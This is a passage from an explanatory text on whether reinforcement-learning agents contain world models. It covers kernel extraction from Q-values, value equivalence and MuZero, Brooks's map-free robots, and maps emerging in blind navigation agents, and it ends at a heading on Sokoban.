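Letcher and colleagues prove that an observer cannot always avoid the need for more goals by using one reward function with many policies or discount factors. For any number of states from four upwards, they construct environments in which no single reward function is enough, even if the observer has the exact Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

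The construction uses three states that the agent can never leave. Suppose their rewards are 0, 1 and 2 per step, and an action in a fourth state leads to them with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The average reward is 1, as it would be with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. After arriving, the agent receives the same reward at every step whatever it does, so changing the discount factor scales the values of all three states by the same factor. The two environments therefore have the same Q-values for every policy and discount factor. A different reward function would distinguish them but leave another pair of environments indistinguishable.

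An earlier design used one goal per state to recover an environment. In *World Value Functions*, Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022) trained an agent to reach every position in a small grid and penalised it for ending at a position other than its goal. They then solved the Bellman equations across all the goals to find where each action led. Their formal results cover only deterministic environments. When they used all positions and all goals, errors in the learned values made some of the inferred moves wrong. Restricting the equations to positions near the agent corrected this, because the values only had to be accurate nearby. The agent could also use the recovered transitions to plan while it was still learning, but planning too early made its learning worse, so they allowed it to plan only once the transitions fitted the values closely.

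Letcher and colleagues show that the error in the recovered kernel is at most proportional to the error in the Q-values, with a constant that depends on M. If two states have almost the same arrival values for every goal, the columns of M are nearly linearly dependent, and small errors in the Q-values can become large errors in the recovered probabilities.

### The successor representation

The successor representation gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state, which is the same kind of information as values for many goals. The number for a given state equals the expected discounted reward the agent would collect if that state gave a reward of 1 on every visit and all others gave 0. A full successor representation therefore amounts to one value function for each state treated as a goal, all under the same policy.

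Suppose again that the agent always takes x and stops at G, with p at 0.7. Starting from A, and counting the start as a visit, its expected discounted visits are 1 to A, 0.63 to B, 0.27 to C and 0.81 to G. Dividing the 0.63 for B by the discount factor gives 0.7, which is p. This works because the agent can reach B only on its first step. The same division would give the wrong transition probability for G, which the agent never reaches directly from A.

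Matrix inversion removes the indirect visits. If Pπ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the agent's policy, the expected visits are

N = I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² + … = (I − γPπ)⁻¹

since each further term adds the visits that take one more step. Reversing this gives Pπ = (I − N⁻¹)/γ. In the example, the calculation subtracts the visits to G that pass through B and C, and the direct probability of going from A to G comes out as 0.

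N always has an inverse, so the exceptional discount factors that can arise with goal-dependent policies don't occur here. But N describes only the actions that the policy takes, so if the agent always takes x, N contains nothing about y. A representation that also stores the visits following each possible first action fixes this, because the observer can use N to work out where every first action leads. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, extend the successor representation to continuous environments and note that it represents a state's future without generating any future states.

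An agent can have a recoverable model of this kind and not use it. In the last section, the agent with a successor representation undervalued A after the reward moved to C. It could have recovered p by inverting its stored numbers, but it never did so to plan again.

### Extracting models from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues also tested P-learning on agents that approximate their Q-values with neural networks. The first test used FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells in four rooms. The researchers trained agents on a set of goal cells, extracted a kernel from each agent and trained new policies entirely inside that kernel. They then tested these policies in the real environment on goals the original agents had never seen, such as reaching a particular cell while avoiding dangerous ones.

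| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Result on unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic moves | 1 | Optimal |
| Wind deflects the agent half the time | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The results with one and four goals fit the theory. In the deterministic version, the researchers added random noise to the rewards to avoid ties, and the extracted kernel had no errors. In the windy version, they constrained the extraction procedure so that each move ends in a neighbouring cell or leaves the agent in place, which cut the unknowns for each action from 68 to 5.

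The teleporting version did better than the theory guarantees, since the theorem for random environments would require 68 goals. But that figure is for the worst case, and outside the four teleport cells every move has only one outcome. A near-optimal score on two new goals also doesn't require every probability to be right.

The second test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Its state includes the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the fingertip. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on four goals, each a target position for the fingertip, although the theory guarantees recovery in a continuous environment only with infinitely many. The learned Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, where 0 is perfect, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012.

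That figure may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the network used for extraction predicts the change in the state and starts out predicting almost no change, which is already nearly right over a short time step. The behavioural results are better evidence. Policies trained inside the extracted model were nearly optimal in the real environment on three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the centre as the training targets, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. None of the training rewards depended on speed. Letcher and colleagues note that no weighted sum of the learned Q-functions would have given the right values for the angle and speed goals, so success on those goals depended on the extracted dynamics.

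When the Reacher experiment was repeated with 42 sizes of neural network, agents that scored higher on their training goals had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between score and model error. This doesn't show that the agents performed well because of the models. Larger networks may represent values more accurately, which would improve both the score and the extraction.

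In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. One agent learned to reach four positions and another to reach four speeds. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But the two models also shared most of their errors. Both extractions used the same kind of network and the same settings, so some of the resemblance may come from the extraction procedure rather than the agents.

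### What the observer needs

Once there are as many goals as states, the equations have a single best-fitting solution for almost any set of Q-values, including wrong ones. Letcher and colleagues point this out for agents that are still learning. The Q-values of such an agent may determine a unique kernel, but that kernel need not resemble the environment, and some of its "probabilities" may even be negative. Finding a unique model in an agent is therefore not evidence that the agent has learned anything true. That evidence has to come from the accuracy of the Q-values or from comparing the model with the environment.

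Here too, the researchers could recover models from the agents, but the experiments don't show that the agents used them. The Reacher agent had no policy for reaching a given joint speed. To get one, the researchers had to extract the dynamics, specify the new reward and train another policy.

P-learning also requires the observer to have the agent's Q-values and know the reward function for each goal, so it doesn't apply to model-free agents that learn a policy without Q-values. An observer who saw only the optimal actions for reaching G and for reaching C could not tell a p of 0.7 from a p of 0.2. Recovering p from actions alone requires goals whose best action changes with p, such as the series of ninety-nine money offers. The theory also doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large finite environments.

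## Value-equivalent models and MuZero

If many transition kernels fit the same Q-values, an agent that plans for a single task can use whichever is easiest to learn. Such an agent challenges the claim that good agents must model their world, though in a different way from the Q-learner. It plans with a model, but the model may be wrong about where actions lead.

### Models that give the same updates

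Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a wrong model is good enough for planning. A planner can evaluate a policy π by repeatedly applying its Bellman update to any function v that gives each state a number:

T_π v(s) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × ( r(s,a,s') + γ v(s') )

Here a is the action that π takes in s. As in the convergence argument for Q-learning, repeated updates bring any starting numbers to the true values of π. Two models, each consisting of a kernel and rewards, are *value-equivalent* for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets.

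In the four-state example with the reward at G, the update for action x in state A is 0.9 × ( p v(B) + (1−p) v(C) ). If v(B) and v(C) are equal, the update doesn't depend on p. A model with p = 0.2 is then as good as one with the true value of 0.7, and so is a model in which x always leads to B. The agent could also merge B and C into one state if its policy takes the same action in both.

A planner that starts with all values at zero and always takes the better action uses only functions of this kind. Its first round of updates gives 1 to both B and C, the second gives 0.9 to A, and the values stop changing after that. All of these models therefore lead it to the correct values and the optimal policy.

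These models fail when the task is to reach C. If x always leads to B in the agent's model, the agent will conclude that it can never reach C and that x in A is worth nothing, when its true value is 0.693. With p at 0.2 in its model, the agent will still choose the right actions, but it will value x at 0.955, so it would turn down a sure reward of 0.8 that it should accept. The merged model can't represent the task because it has no separate state C to attach the reward to.

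### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only remove models from the class of value-equivalent models. The true model always stays in that class if it was among the candidates.

Adding a function does not always rule out more models. If a model gives the right updates for two functions, it also gives the right updates for any weighted sum of them, so only linearly independent functions add new requirements. Covering all the policies is easier, because it takes only enough policies to include every action in every state. In the four-state example, "always x" and "always y" are enough.

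With those two policies, each independent function gives one equation for each of the eight state-action pairs. Four independent functions give 32 equations for the 32 entries of the kernel, and only the true kernel satisfies them all. Three can be enough, since the probabilities for each pair must also sum to 1. In general, the class contains only the true kernel when the policies cover every action in every state and every possible function of the state is a weighted sum of the chosen ones. Then, if the agent's model is too simple to represent the true kernel, no model it can represent satisfies all the equations.

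The same linear algebra explains why Q-values for enough goals identify a kernel. But Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent should match only the updates it will use in planning, which leaves it a wide choice of models instead of a single kernel. For instance, an agent that stores one value for each group of similar states can't distinguish two models that agree on how likely each action is to lead to each group.

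### Where a limited model should be accurate

This freedom matters most when the model is too small to represent the environment accurately in every respect. The usual way to learn a model is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the transition probabilities that make the observed transitions as probable as possible, regardless of which errors will affect the agent's decisions.

Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states. Entering state 1 earns a reward of 1, and every action in states 2 and 3 leads back to state 1. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions a and b, and the better action is the one more likely to keep it there. The model can represent only distributions that give states 1 and 3 the same probability.

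| | Action a leads to 1, 2, 3 | Action b leads to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The maximum-likelihood fit matches the chance of moving to state 2 exactly, but this doesn't help the agent choose because states 2 and 3 are equally valuable. To do so, it halves the chance of staying in state 1, so the agent wrongly picks b. The value-equivalent fit gets the chance of moving to state 2 badly wrong but comes as close as it can to the 0.6, so the agent correctly picks a.

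Their experiments show the same effect on a larger scale. They gathered a million transitions from an agent acting at random, fitted a model by each method, planned a policy inside the model and tested it in the real environment. The environments included a version of the FourRooms grid and Catch, a game with 250 states in which the player moves a paddle under a falling ball. To limit the models' capacity, they required each action's transition table to be the product of two narrower tables, so that every move in effect had to pass through one of a few intermediate groups of states. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and their advantage was largest when the limit was tightest. These models also did better at balancing a pole on a cart, where both the model and the value function were neural networks.

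Good predictions on test data don't guarantee good planning either. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a paper on environment models written as computer programs, describes an extreme case in which a model matched the environment to within 10⁻⁹ on every case tested, but an agent planning with it obtained essentially none of the available reward. All of the model's errors were in cases the test didn't cover.

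### Proper value equivalence

The original definition leaves open which functions to choose. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes that choice by comparing models after k rounds of updates instead of one, and letting k grow without limit. The starting function then no longer matters, because the updates converge to the policy's value function from any starting point. A model is *properly value-equivalent* for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same values in the model as in the environment.

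Proper value equivalence is a weaker requirement because it uses only functions that are the values of some policy. Under the original definition, a function that gives B and C different numbers rules out a wrong p, even if no policy could produce those numbers.

In the four-state example, matching every policy's values still determines p. Under a policy that takes x in A and B but y in C, B is worth more than C, so the value of A depends on p. It is 0.832 if p is 0.7 and 0.511 if p is 0.2. But if the environment is changed so that both actions lead to G from B and from C, then B and C are each worth 1 under every policy. No policy's values then depend on p, so a model with any p is properly value-equivalent, even with all policies covered.

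Any of these models is enough for optimal planning on the given reward. Every policy has the same values in the model as in the environment, so a policy that is best in the model is also best in the environment. Grimm and colleagues show that matching the values of all deterministic policies is enough. Leaving out even one removes the guarantee, since it may be the only optimal policy and the model may undervalue it.

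They also trained a model of a four-room grid to match the values of all policies, then followed the optimal policy inside it. The simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment doesn't allow, but these errors balanced out, so the values were still right. An agent using this model to reach the reward would do well, but the model would mislead someone trying to learn the layout of the rooms.

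### How MuZero works

The best-known agent of this type is MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it as a successor to AlphaZero, which plans its moves with the help of a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero has no simulator and has to learn a substitute. It consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

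- The *representation function* turns the recent observations, such as the board or the screen, into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy, meaning a probability for each action.

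To choose a move, MuZero encodes the present situation as a hidden state and runs a Monte Carlo tree search from it. Each simulation follows actions down a tree of hypothetical futures. At every point it takes the action with the highest score, which combines the action's average value so far with a bonus. The bonus is larger for actions with a higher probability under the predicted policy and smaller for actions already tried often. When the simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics function supplies a new hidden state and the prediction function estimates its value. The search then averages this estimate into the value of each action along the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari games, MuZero picks an action with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it.

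To train, MuZero encodes the first situation in a stretch of a past game and applies the dynamics function five times, using the actions the player took. At each step it compares its predictions of the reward, value and policy with their targets. The reward target is the reward that followed. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the next few rewards plus a later estimate from the search. The policy target is the share of simulations the search gave to each action. MuZero adjusts all three functions together to reduce the errors.

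This training does not require the hidden state to reproduce the board or the screen, or to match the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". In the four-state example with the reward at G, training would not penalize MuZero for giving B and C the same hidden state, because both have the same value, the same best action and the same consequences.

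MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without knowing the rules in advance. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, and it beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, in 42 of them. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a version of the network by Q-learning without any search on Ms. Pac-Man. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

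The benefit of searching during play varied between games. In Go, MuZero's search matched one that used the perfect simulator, even with 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even when it took its move straight from the predicted policy, apparently because the policy had learned most of what search could add by the end of training.

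### What MuZero's model gets right and wrong

Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces a measure of how far its model is from proper value equivalence. But this holds only for the policy MuZero is currently following, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires value equivalence for every deterministic policy. When they also trained the model to match the values of stored past policies, the median Atari score improved by a small but significant amount.

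He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how much this gap matters. They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three environments: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and the Atari game Breakout. They used each agent's model to predict the total reward from a sequence of actions and compared the prediction with the actual total.

For the agent's own policy, predictions a step or two ahead were almost perfect, but the errors grew steadily as the models predicted further ahead. So the models weren't fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had generated their training data. The errors were larger for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later. This limits planning, since an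 agent can't find a better policy by searching a model that undervalues it.

He and colleagues tested this by removing the predicted policy from the search, so that the search no longer favoured any action. They also replaced the value network's estimates with simulated play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it had some success, though much less than the same search with a perfect model. When they restored the predicted policy, searching the learned model did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. So besides saving time, the predicted policy keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

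He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's success may come less from planning than from the model's effect on learning, since the model gives the networks a richer way to represent values and policies. They cite earlier work by Hamrick and colleagues, who found that planning helps mostly during training, by producing better data and targets, and adds little afterwards in most environments.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examines what MuZero's hidden states contain. The researchers trained MuZero together with a decoder, an extra network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state, on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. In the board games, the reconstructions stayed accurate for several simulated moves and then began to blur. In the Atari games, they became unreliable sooner, especially for small moving objects, and in Breakout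 the decoder failed to show the ball at all.

These pictures are imperfect evidence about the ordinary MuZero. The decoder's errors also helped shape the hidden states during training, so those states may contain more detail than the ordinary MuZero's. The pictures may also leave out information that the hidden states contain, such as the position of the missing ball. The agent played Breakout well, which is hard to do without information about the ball, and a decoder loses little accuracy by leaving out a few pixels.

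In the Gomoku search trees, Guei and colleagues found simulated moves that placed a stone on an occupied point and others that continued after one side had won, neither of which the real game allows. Yet the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so these impossible futures did little harm to the choice of move. In Go, overestimated and underestimated values tended to cancel out when the search averaged them. Averaging was not enough in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, where play got worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations.

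### When actions have random outcomes

MuZero's dynamics function gives a single next hidden state for each action, although many environments involve chance. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) examines how models of this type handle randomness. It studies a family of training methods that includes MuZero's and *value-aware model learning*, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues developed before the work on value equivalence. A 2018 version of value-aware model learning trains a model so that the average value of its predicted next states matches the average value of the real ones. A model that does this perfectly gives the correct Bellman update for the agent's current value function.

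In practice the agent can't compute the real average, so it compares samples. If the model is random too, this introduces a bias. In the task of reaching C, with p at 0.7, suppose the agent draws one next state from its model, observes one from the environment and takes the squared difference between their values as its error. The error is zero when the two states match and always the same size when they differ. With the correct p of 0.7, the model's samples will differ from the environment's 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). With a model in which x always leads to B, they will differ only 30% of the time. Training will therefore favour the second model, in which the agent can never reach C.

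Voelcker and colleagues call such a training objective *uncalibrated*, because a wrong model can score better than the right one. This happens because the error includes the variance of the model's own predictions, which favors models with too little randomness. The remedy is to draw several samples from the model, estimate that variance and subtract it. In the example, the corrected error is lowest at exactly 0.7. If the agent trains its value function through the same simulated steps, as MuZero does, a random model also distorts the values, and this correction isn't enough to make each state's value correct. Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning the values separately by a standard method.

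A deterministic model avoids the bias. Under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model of hidden states can provably give the correct average value one step ahead, even in a random environment. In the task of reaching C, such a model could send the agent from A to a hidden state worth 0.693 on arrival. No real state has that value, since entering C is worth 1 and entering B is worth 0.561. The model would give the correct value of x without representing B, C or the fact that chance decides between them.

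In small random environments, the corrected method predicted values most accurately, except where there was almost no randomness. In a harder test with simulated humanoids and dogs, it clearly improved MuZero-style training for the humanoids but made less difference for the dogs. Random models did better than deterministic ones with the dogs, even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness in the model makes it harder for the agent to exploit the model's errors.

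A model can also predict rewards accurately and still fail at planning. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, tested five sizes of TD-MPC2, a control agent that learns similarly to MuZero, on making a simulated cheetah run. All five had small errors in predicted rewards, between 0.028 and 0.091. Their errors in predicted hidden states varied much more, from 0.28 to 2.62, and the largest model had the highest. It scored 0.9 on the task, while the best model scored 91.5. Vakalis concludes that researchers should check a model's dynamics as well as its rewards and values. But the failed model's error in predicted values was also more than twice that of any other model, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on reward predictions than against value equivalence. It also comes from only one task, and the same large model performed well on some others.

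### A used model without the full dynamics

MuZero has a used model, as the first section defines the term. When He and colleagues replaced the learned model with a perfect one and left the search unchanged, the agent performed differently, so the model's predictions help to determine the agent's actions. Anyone can also query the dynamics function for the result of an action, but it returns a reward and another hidden state, which may not correspond to any single state of the environment.

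This makes MuZero a counterexample to one version of the claim about world models, because an agent can plan very well without an accurate estimate of the transition kernel. Its training neither requires nor rules out a world model in the strict sense that Richens and colleagues use. In Go, a single stone can decide the game, so a hidden state good enough to predict the winner probably has to contain most of the board. How much of the environment a value-equivalent model leaves out depends on how much is irrelevant to the reward.

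These omissions become a problem when the reward changes. Suppose the agent has merged B and C while learning to reach G, and the reward then moves to C. An agent with the true kernel could simply plan again, but this one must first learn a new representation, because its hidden states no longer distinguish B from C. In this respect it is like the Q-learner, despite its elaborate search.

A model can leave out less when it has to serve several goals. *VPFlow* (2026) applies value equivalence to goal-conditioned agents and treats two predicted states as equivalent for a goal if they have the same value for that goal. B and C are equivalent for the goal of reaching G but not for the goal of reaching C, so an agent that uses one model for both goals has to distinguish them and get p right.

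## Robots built without internal maps

MuZero's model may leave out much of the environment, but MuZero still plans with it. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, set out to build machines that moved around without planning from a model. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most researchers at the time divided a mobile robot's control system into three parts. A sensing system turned sensor readings into a world model, a planning system decided what to do, and an execution system carried out the plan.

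### Sensing the world instead of storing a copy

Brooks's objections to this division were largely practical. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), he points out that all sensors make errors, that different sensors often disagree, and that conditions around a robot change quickly. Every part of the chain also has to work before the robot can move. A stored description of a room takes a lot of computation to build and goes out of date as soon as someone moves a chair. A robot that looks again has current information. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks therefore argued for using the world as its own model.

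The four-state example shows the appeal of building a robot without a map. Suppose the robot can sense which state it is in, and a fixed circuit makes it take action x in every state. This policy is optimal for reaching G whatever the value of p. If p drifts from 0.7 to 0.2, the circuit needs no change, whereas an agent with a stored kernel has an entry to correct.

Brooks also warned against inferring a complicated mechanism from complicated behaviour. A robot that only turns away from nearby objects will take an intricate path through a crowded office because of how the objects are arranged, but an observer may think the robot planned it.

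### One robot, layer by layer

Brooks called his design the *subsumption architecture*. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a recognisable behaviour, and new layers go on top of those that already work. Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had wheels and a ring of sonar sensors.

Allen's lowest layer avoids contact. It treats every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance. It adds up the forces and, if the total is strong enough, moves the robot in the direction of the total force. With this layer alone, Allen stands still in an empty room and backs away from anyone who approaches.

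The next layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random heading, adds a pull in that direction to the repulsive forces, and sends the motors the resulting command in place of the lower layer's. Brooks called this replacement *suppression*. The lower layer keeps running, so if the new one fails or responds too slowly, the robot still avoids obstacles.

A third layer explores by looking for a distant place that seems reachable and replacing the random heading with one that leads there. Dodging obstacles pushes the robot off course, so this layer tracks how far the robot has moved and corrects the heading, which means even Allen has a little memory.

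Each layer consists of small modules that hold a few variables and send each other short messages. The modules have no shared memory, and none of them holds a full description of the room.

Brooks's 1986 plan listed eight levels of competence, more than the robot achieved. The level directly above exploring was to build a map and plan routes with it. Brooks considered map-making "of crucial importance" for cheap robots that do useful work around people.

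### What Allen, Herbert and Genghis could do

The robot Allen wandered through unprepared laboratories and computer rooms, avoiding people and furniture, but nobody could send it to a particular room.

Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's group, looked for empty drink cans in offices, picked them up with an arm and carried them away. Its modules coordinated mostly by sensing changes in the world instead of sending each other messages. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a light beam between the fingers. Herbert's behaviour was impressive for its time, but it didn't complete the whole job reliably.

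Genghis was a six-legged robot that walked over rough ground and followed warm bodies with infrared sensors. Its gait came from several dozen small modules, most of which controlled individual legs. As with Allen, nobody could send it to a particular place.

These robots worked in the physical world, with noisy sensors and very little computation. But their builders fixed each robot's narrow range of tasks in advance, and usually had to rewire it to give it a new goal.

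### Three claims the robots might support

The robots could be evidence for three different claims: that a robot needs no central symbolic model, that it needs no explicit model of any kind, or that it needs no information about its environment.

Allen, Herbert and Genghis support the claim about central symbolic models well, because none of them had a single description of the world that all its parts consulted. Such central descriptions were also Brooks's main target. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes his later reply to critics who thought he had banned representation altogether. Brooks called that criticism "invalid" and allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world".

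The robots also show that some tasks don't require an explicit model. Genghis could walk, and Allen could avoid obstacles, without a stored estimate of what each action leads to. They resemble the Q-learner in this respect, although it learned its table and the robots' builders designed their circuits.

The robots still need information about their environment to succeed. Their sensors supply information about the present, and their wiring depends on facts about what their actions do. Allen's rule works because driving away from an obstacle increases the distance to it. If someone swapped the motor connections, the same circuit would drive Allen into walls. Herbert's grasp works only because an object between its fingers will normally still be there when they close.

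Brooks and his colleagues knew these facts, or discovered them while debugging, and built the results into the robots. They did the modelling before the robot was switched on. In this respect, a reactive circuit is like a table of responses worked out in advance. Such a table may become very large as the number of situations and goals grows.

### Tasks about things that aren't there

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agrees with Brooks that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. A creature that perceives the right features can cope with fairly complex surroundings by reacting to them. But he disputes how far this extends. By his account, Brooks held that 97% of behaviour involves no representation and that researchers should understand this part before attempting the rest.

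Reacting to the present situation works only if that situation determines what to do. It often doesn't when an agent has to prepare for a future danger or anticipate what someone else will do. Kirsh adds that concepts make perception, learning and control easier even where they aren't strictly necessary. An agent that recognises a cup as the same kind of thing from every angle can apply what it learns about cups to many tasks.

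The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made the objection more precise in 1994 by describing "representation-hungry" problems. Some of these concern things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as a holiday someone might take next year. Others require an agent to respond in the same way to things that have little physically in common, such as all the valuable objects in a room. A sensor can't simply detect the relevant property in either case. Walking and avoiding walls are not problems of this type, so success at them is weak evidence about representation-hungry problems.

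Brooks mainly answered that researchers should work on movement and survival before reasoning. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that move around and survive than to add human reasoning, so reasoning may be fairly simple once the rest is in place. A defender of Brooks could add that people often keep information about absent things outside their heads, on shopping lists and signposts. But an agent still has to know what to write and how to use it later. These replies also don't show that a purely reactive robot could plan a holiday.

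The objection does not show that a robot needs a transition kernel. A robot that remembers a can behind a closed door has information about the present state of the world. It needs to predict what its actions lead to only if it uses that memory to work out how to get the can.

### The steam governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered a different sort of example, the centrifugal governor that James Watt adapted to keep steam engines running at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. The governor has no steps for measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction, as another design might.

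Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms doesn't represent the engine's speed, because the angle and the speed continuously influence each other. He proposed that much of cognition might work this way, in which case equations describing coupled change would explain it better than internal symbols would. William Bechtel, another philosopher, replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it varies with the speed and the valve responds to it for that reason. Clark and Toribio could accept either view, because the engine's speed is always physically present to the governor.

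Even if Bechtel is right, the arms track only the engine's present state. The fact that less steam slows the engine is built into the linkage. If an engineer reversed the linkage, a fast engine would receive more steam and run faster still. Like Allen, the governor works because its builder knew what its actions would do.

### Toto: a map made of behaviours

Around 1990 Maja Matarić, a student of Brooks, built a robot called Toto that could return to places it had visited. Its lower layers followed walls and avoided obstacles. Another layer recognised landmarks, such as a wall on the left or a corridor running north, from sonar and compass readings that stayed consistent for a while.

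Whenever Toto found a new landmark, an unused module recorded the landmark's type, compass direction, approximate length and rough position, and linked to the modules for neighbouring landmarks. Together these modules made up a map. When Toto returned to a landmark, the matching module became active and primed its neighbour to activate next.

To send Toto somewhere, a user activated the module for the destination. That module sent a signal to its neighbours, which passed it on, adding the length of each landmark along the way. The module for Toto's present location then steered the robot towards the neighbour with the shortest total distance. This is much like solving a Bellman equation, with distances in place of discounted rewards. Toto didn't have to relearn anything when the destination changed, because the module for the new destination could send a new signal.

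Toto therefore had an explicit model and used it to choose its actions. But it had no central symbolic model, because the map was spread across modules that also helped to steer. The map was also sparse. It recorded which landmark followed which, while the lower layers handled chairs and passers-by using fresh sonar readings.

Brooks's approach thus produced a map once a robot had to reach many destinations. One successful design can't prove that a map was necessary. Richens and colleagues, responding to Brooks, set out to prove this kind of necessity.

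### Maps in the memories of blind agents

Matarić designed Toto to have a map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested whether a map would form in agents that were not designed to have one and were rewarded only for approaching and reaching a goal.

The agents moved through 3D scans of real houses. They had no vision or touch. At each step they received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start. A general-purpose recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, chose whether to move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop.

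In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time, largely by following walls. Their average path efficiency was 63%, where 100% means taking the shortest path every time and a failure counts as 0. A hand-written wall-following algorithm scored 46%, even though an oracle supplied the direction to turn at each wall. Agents without memory, which could use only their latest observation, almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

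To see what the memory contained, the researchers copied it from an agent that had reached its goal into a second blind agent, trained to repeat journeys using such memories. The second agent took shortcuts, some of them through places the first had not visited, and its efficiency was 85%. With an empty memory, or one from an untrained network led along the same path, it scored about 13 points lower. That difference measures the memory's contribution better than the gap between 63% and 85%, because the second agent repeated only journeys that the first had completed. The memory was equally useful for the return journey, so it contained more than a list of moves to repeat.

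The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the trained agent's memory. Its plans overlapped the real ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. Some of this accuracy came from what the separate network had learned about typical houses. For instance, it often drew a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed, as in a corridor.

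Anyone who knows how the agent moves can use a floor plan to work out where each move leads, so the memory contains part of a recoverable model. The transplants show that another agent can learn to use this information, but not that the first agent chose its moves by predicting their results.

Maps did not appear in every case. When Wijmans and colleagues tested agents with depth cameras, a trained agent's memory gave better floor plans than an untrained one's by one measure and worse by another. This may be because an agent that can see a doorway does not need to remember it. Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. These agents learned nearly the shortest paths between many pairs of points in that house but never reached the goal in a new one. The layout of the training house might be recoverable from their policy, but they had learned it during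 training instead of discovering it on each visit.

Reward alone does not always produce spatial memory. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a large grid world of which they saw only a small window. The researchers also trained the agents to predict their own position. From an agent's memory, they could then estimate its position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future with better than chance accuracy. Without the extra training, the estimates were no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. One reason the blind agents differed may be that they received their position at every step, while the foragers had to work it out.

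Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, disturbed an agent's memory directly. Their agent saw only a 3×3 patch of each maze and reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. Disturbing the patterns of network activity most closely related to the shape of its paths doubled the length of its routes and halved its success rate. The agent therefore relied on this activity, but its performance could also have dropped this way if the activity encoded a choice of route instead of a map.

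### Plans inside a Sokoban player

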